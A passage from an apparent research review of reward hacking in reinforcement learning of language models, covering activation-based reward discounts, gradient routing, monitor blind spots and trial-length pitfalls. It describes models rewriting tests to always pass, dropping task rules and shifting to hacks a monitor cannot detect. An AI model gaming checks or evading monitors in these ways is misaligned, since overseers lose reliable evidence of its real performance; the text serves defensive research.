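The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. An engineer who introduced a defence at step 10 and checked it at step 20 would have seen hacking decline, even if the defence did nothing.

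Wu and Tang found that hacking returned when honest attempts earned too little reward. On easier problems, hacking didn't return in Phi-4-mini, which kept solving them honestly, but it did return in Llama, which solved fewer. They also capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner when the cap was lower. This agrees with the penalty experiments, in which honest attempts had to succeed often enough to earn more than hacking.

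They suggest that the policy learned what a passing output looks like from the honest attempts, which led to the better hack. A simpler explanation is that the policy occasionally produced print statements and GRPO reinforced them because they always passed. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Discounting hacks by their activations

Wu and Tang's defence relies on a direction in the model's activations. They found it by comparing activations on pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. None of the sentences were about programming, so the method needs no labelled examples of the hack. They then measured how far each response's activations pointed in this direction.

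The paper's formula takes the activations from the last token of the prompt. This would give every response in a group the same score, so the method presumably uses activations from the response instead.

Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a response's score exceeds its group's mean. If $z$ is positive, the more successful version of the method replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r'=r\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right).$$

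Responses with scores below the mean keep their reward. A successful hack normally earns 3.5, and a failed solution that compiles earns 0.5. For a hack with $z=1$, setting $\alpha=1$ reduces the reward to 0.94, which is still better than failing. Setting $\alpha=2$ reduces it to −1.62, which is worse than failing. This probably explains why the final hack rate was 84.0% with $\alpha=1$ and 24.9% with $\alpha=2$.

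The table gives hack rates after training, measured on test problems where the model could still rewrite the tests. The judge penalty used Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag suspected hacks.

| Model | No defence | Judge penalty | Activation discount | Trained without access to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | – | 18.1% | – |
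| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | – | 16.0% | – |

The discount reduced hacking in all four models but didn't eliminate it, and the remaining hacks could matter if training continued. In the audit experiments, policies that began with hacks in about a quarter of responses exceeded 50% within 40 training steps without a defence.

The method also has a weakness that could grow over time. Each response's score is compared with its group's mean, so if all 16 responses are hacks, those below the mean keep their full reward while the others lose theirs. Training then favours hacks with a weaker signature. Wu and Tang found that the direction barely changed during reinforcement learning, but they tested this in runs without the discount, where the policy gained nothing by changing its activations.

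### Hacks that the monitor misses

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor designed to detect some forms of a hack reliably and never detect others. The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on Countdown-Code, the number game with an editable test file. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had already given the model a hack rate of 4.7%.

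The monitor flagged every response that replaced the test with one that always passed, but not responses that removed the rule against reusing numbers or changed the problem to an easier one. Penalising flagged responses stopped the policy from making the test always pass, but the policy learned to remove the rule in about 26% of responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

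A developer with only this monitor would have seen a hack rate of zero. Ward and colleagues also ranked the runs by a score such a developer could calculate, the training reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Among the runs that didn't use their own method, one with the penalty ranked first, although 28% of its responses were hacks.

Six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model gave similar results over 500 to 2,000 steps. In one, the model answered questions about objects and earned extra reward for unnecessary words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". When flagged responses were penalised, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, penalising flagged responses and filtering them out both reduced detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones.

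Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so their experiments don't show how common such failures are. They also cite earlier evidence that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach the model to hide misbehaviour.

### Gradient routing

Their alternative, gradient routing, uses the monitor's flags to choose which weights to update and leaves the rewards unchanged. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of weights, called adapters, one to keep after training and one to discard.

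Both adapters are active when the policy samples responses. An unflagged response updates both, while a flagged response updates only the disposable adapter, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the disposable adapter, along with whatever the policy learned there. The method also trains the retained adapter alone on separate tasks without a loophole, so that the model still works after the deletion.

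| Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged responses | about 26% |
| Two adapters, but every response updates both | about 22% |
| Gradient routing, after deletion | 1.6% |

With both adapters active, the policy made the test pass automatically in up to 38% of responses. Deleting the disposable adapter removed nearly all of these hacks, and the types of hack that the monitor couldn't detect never became common. The final model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the task that couldn't be hacked. The result depends on the routing, because deleting an adapter without routing left many hacks (third row).

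It isn't obvious why this works, since an undetected hack also updates the retained adapter. A group of eight responses might contain four detected hacks, one undetected hack and three failures.

| Treatment of the detected hacks | Advantage of the undetected hack |
|---|---|
| Reward reset to 0 | +2.65 |
| Dropped before normalisation | +1.73 |
| Gradient routing | +1.55 |

(Gradient routing subtracts the mean reward of the unflagged responses but divides by the standard deviation of the whole group.)

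Penalising the detected hacks raises the undetected hack's score relative to the rest of its group, so training reinforces it more. Gradient routing and dropping the detected hacks both avoid this, and they give the undetected hack nearly the same advantage. The two methods probably differ mainly in what the policy samples next. With gradient routing, the detected hack still earns its reward, so the policy keeps using it and is less likely to find another.

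This explanation can't account for all the results. In some of the simpler tasks, the policy produced undetectable hacks throughout training, yet deleting the disposable adapter still removed them. Ward and colleagues suggest that this adapter may also learn features that both kinds of hack share, but they say their evidence for this is limited.

Gradient routing can fail when the detectable and undetectable hacks have too little in common. In an addition task, swapping the two left the final model with a hack rate of about 60%. In a sorting task, the policy hacked so consistently that it produced no honest solutions to reinforce. It therefore never learned to solve the task honestly, and removing the hack couldn't uncover that ability.

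Ward and colleagues suspect that training on the separate tasks would become critical in longer Countdown-Code runs. Omitting it made no significant difference in the 200-step runs, but performance on two of the six simpler tasks fell almost to zero without it.

### Rewards made from the model's own outputs

Some of the clearest evidence on longer training comes from rewards that don't use reference answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for agreement between responses, such as majority voting, with rewards for the model's confidence in its output. Performance rose and then fell with every method they tested. Gupta and Joshi's figure of roughly 1,000 steps before even the most stable settings collapsed comes from this study.

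He and colleagues explain this by showing that these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly in 60% of attempts, and a second correctly in 30% but with the same wrong answer in 50%. Rewarding the most common answer pushes accuracy towards 100% on the first problem and 0% on the second, so average accuracy rises from 45% to at most 50%. If the second kind of problem were twice as common as the first, the average would fall from 40% to 33%.

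The final outcome therefore depends on how often the starting model's preferred answer is right. He et al. found that the starting model also had more influence than engineering choices on when collapse occurred. They used the training step at which a model collapses to predict how well it will respond to reinforcement learning.

Short trials of such rewards can be misleading. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded the model's certainty about its own responses. The policy exploited the reward near step 100 when a frozen copy of the model calculated it. Training held up for 150 steps when the policy being trained calculated the reward instead, but the same kind of reward collapsed in longer runs by other researchers. The ten-epoch masking run also ended well before 1,000 steps.

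He and colleagues found that small datasets prevented collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. In early results, training also kept improving without the usual collapse when rewards came from self-verification, which uses tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

### Trial lengths and the onset of hacking

A trial gives little evidence that a defence prevents hacking if the trial ends before hacking would have started without the defence. The table compares the length of each defended run with when hacking started in the undefended run, for settings where researchers tested both.

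| Setting | Hacking without a defence | Defence trial | Result with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a 10% tolerance | Nearly all wrong answers accepted by step 50 | Trusted check every 10 steps, 500 steps | Slower learning, trigger remains |
| LeetCode with editable tests, Phi-4-mini | Returns at about step 25 | Activation discount, 200 steps | 24.9% hacks |
| LeetCode with a replaceable test function | Regular after 80–100 steps | Penalty, 400 steps | Most runs hacked |
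| Countdown-Code after demonstrations with hacks | Two of six models within 100 steps | Gradient routing, 200 steps | 1.6% hacks |
| Train puzzles | Reward and true performance diverge at about step 250 | Stricter check, about 500 steps | No such divergence |

All these trials ran for at least twice as long as hacking took to appear without a defence, so they can show whether the defence affected the original hack. The 40-step audits instead tested whether a defence could remove an established hack.

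A 200-step trial would be too short in some other settings. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker seemed reliable until about step 450. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in a model judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Longer training doesn't always lead to hacking, however, as the 800-step MBPP runs showed.

Step counts are also not directly comparable, because steps differ in size. Over 200 steps, Wu and Tang's 256 responses per step add up to 51,200, while the 1,024 per step that Ward and colleagues sampled on Countdown-Code add up to 204,800. Ward and colleagues also split each batch into four updates, so their policy had far more opportunity to change.

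The time a policy takes to find the original hack is also a poor predictor of how long it will take to find a replacement. Suppose a defence blocks the common hack completely, but the policy produces another that the defence cannot detect, on average once in 100,000 responses. A run with 51,200 responses has a 40% chance of sampling the new hack at least once. Extending the run to 1,000 steps of the same size raises this to 92%. Training would usually need to reward the new hack many times before it spread, so even a run that sampled it might end with a hack rate near zero.

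A flat curve at the end of a run can also be misleading because the learning rate may by then be too low for the policy to change much, whether or not the defence still works. Both Egashira and colleagues and Ward and colleagues lowered the learning rate on a cosine schedule. If it ended at zero, as is usual, the learning rate in Ward and colleagues' 200-step runs averaged only about 6% of its peak over the last 50 steps. A better test would hold the learning rate steady after the hack rate levels off and continue training for several times as long as the original hack took to appear.
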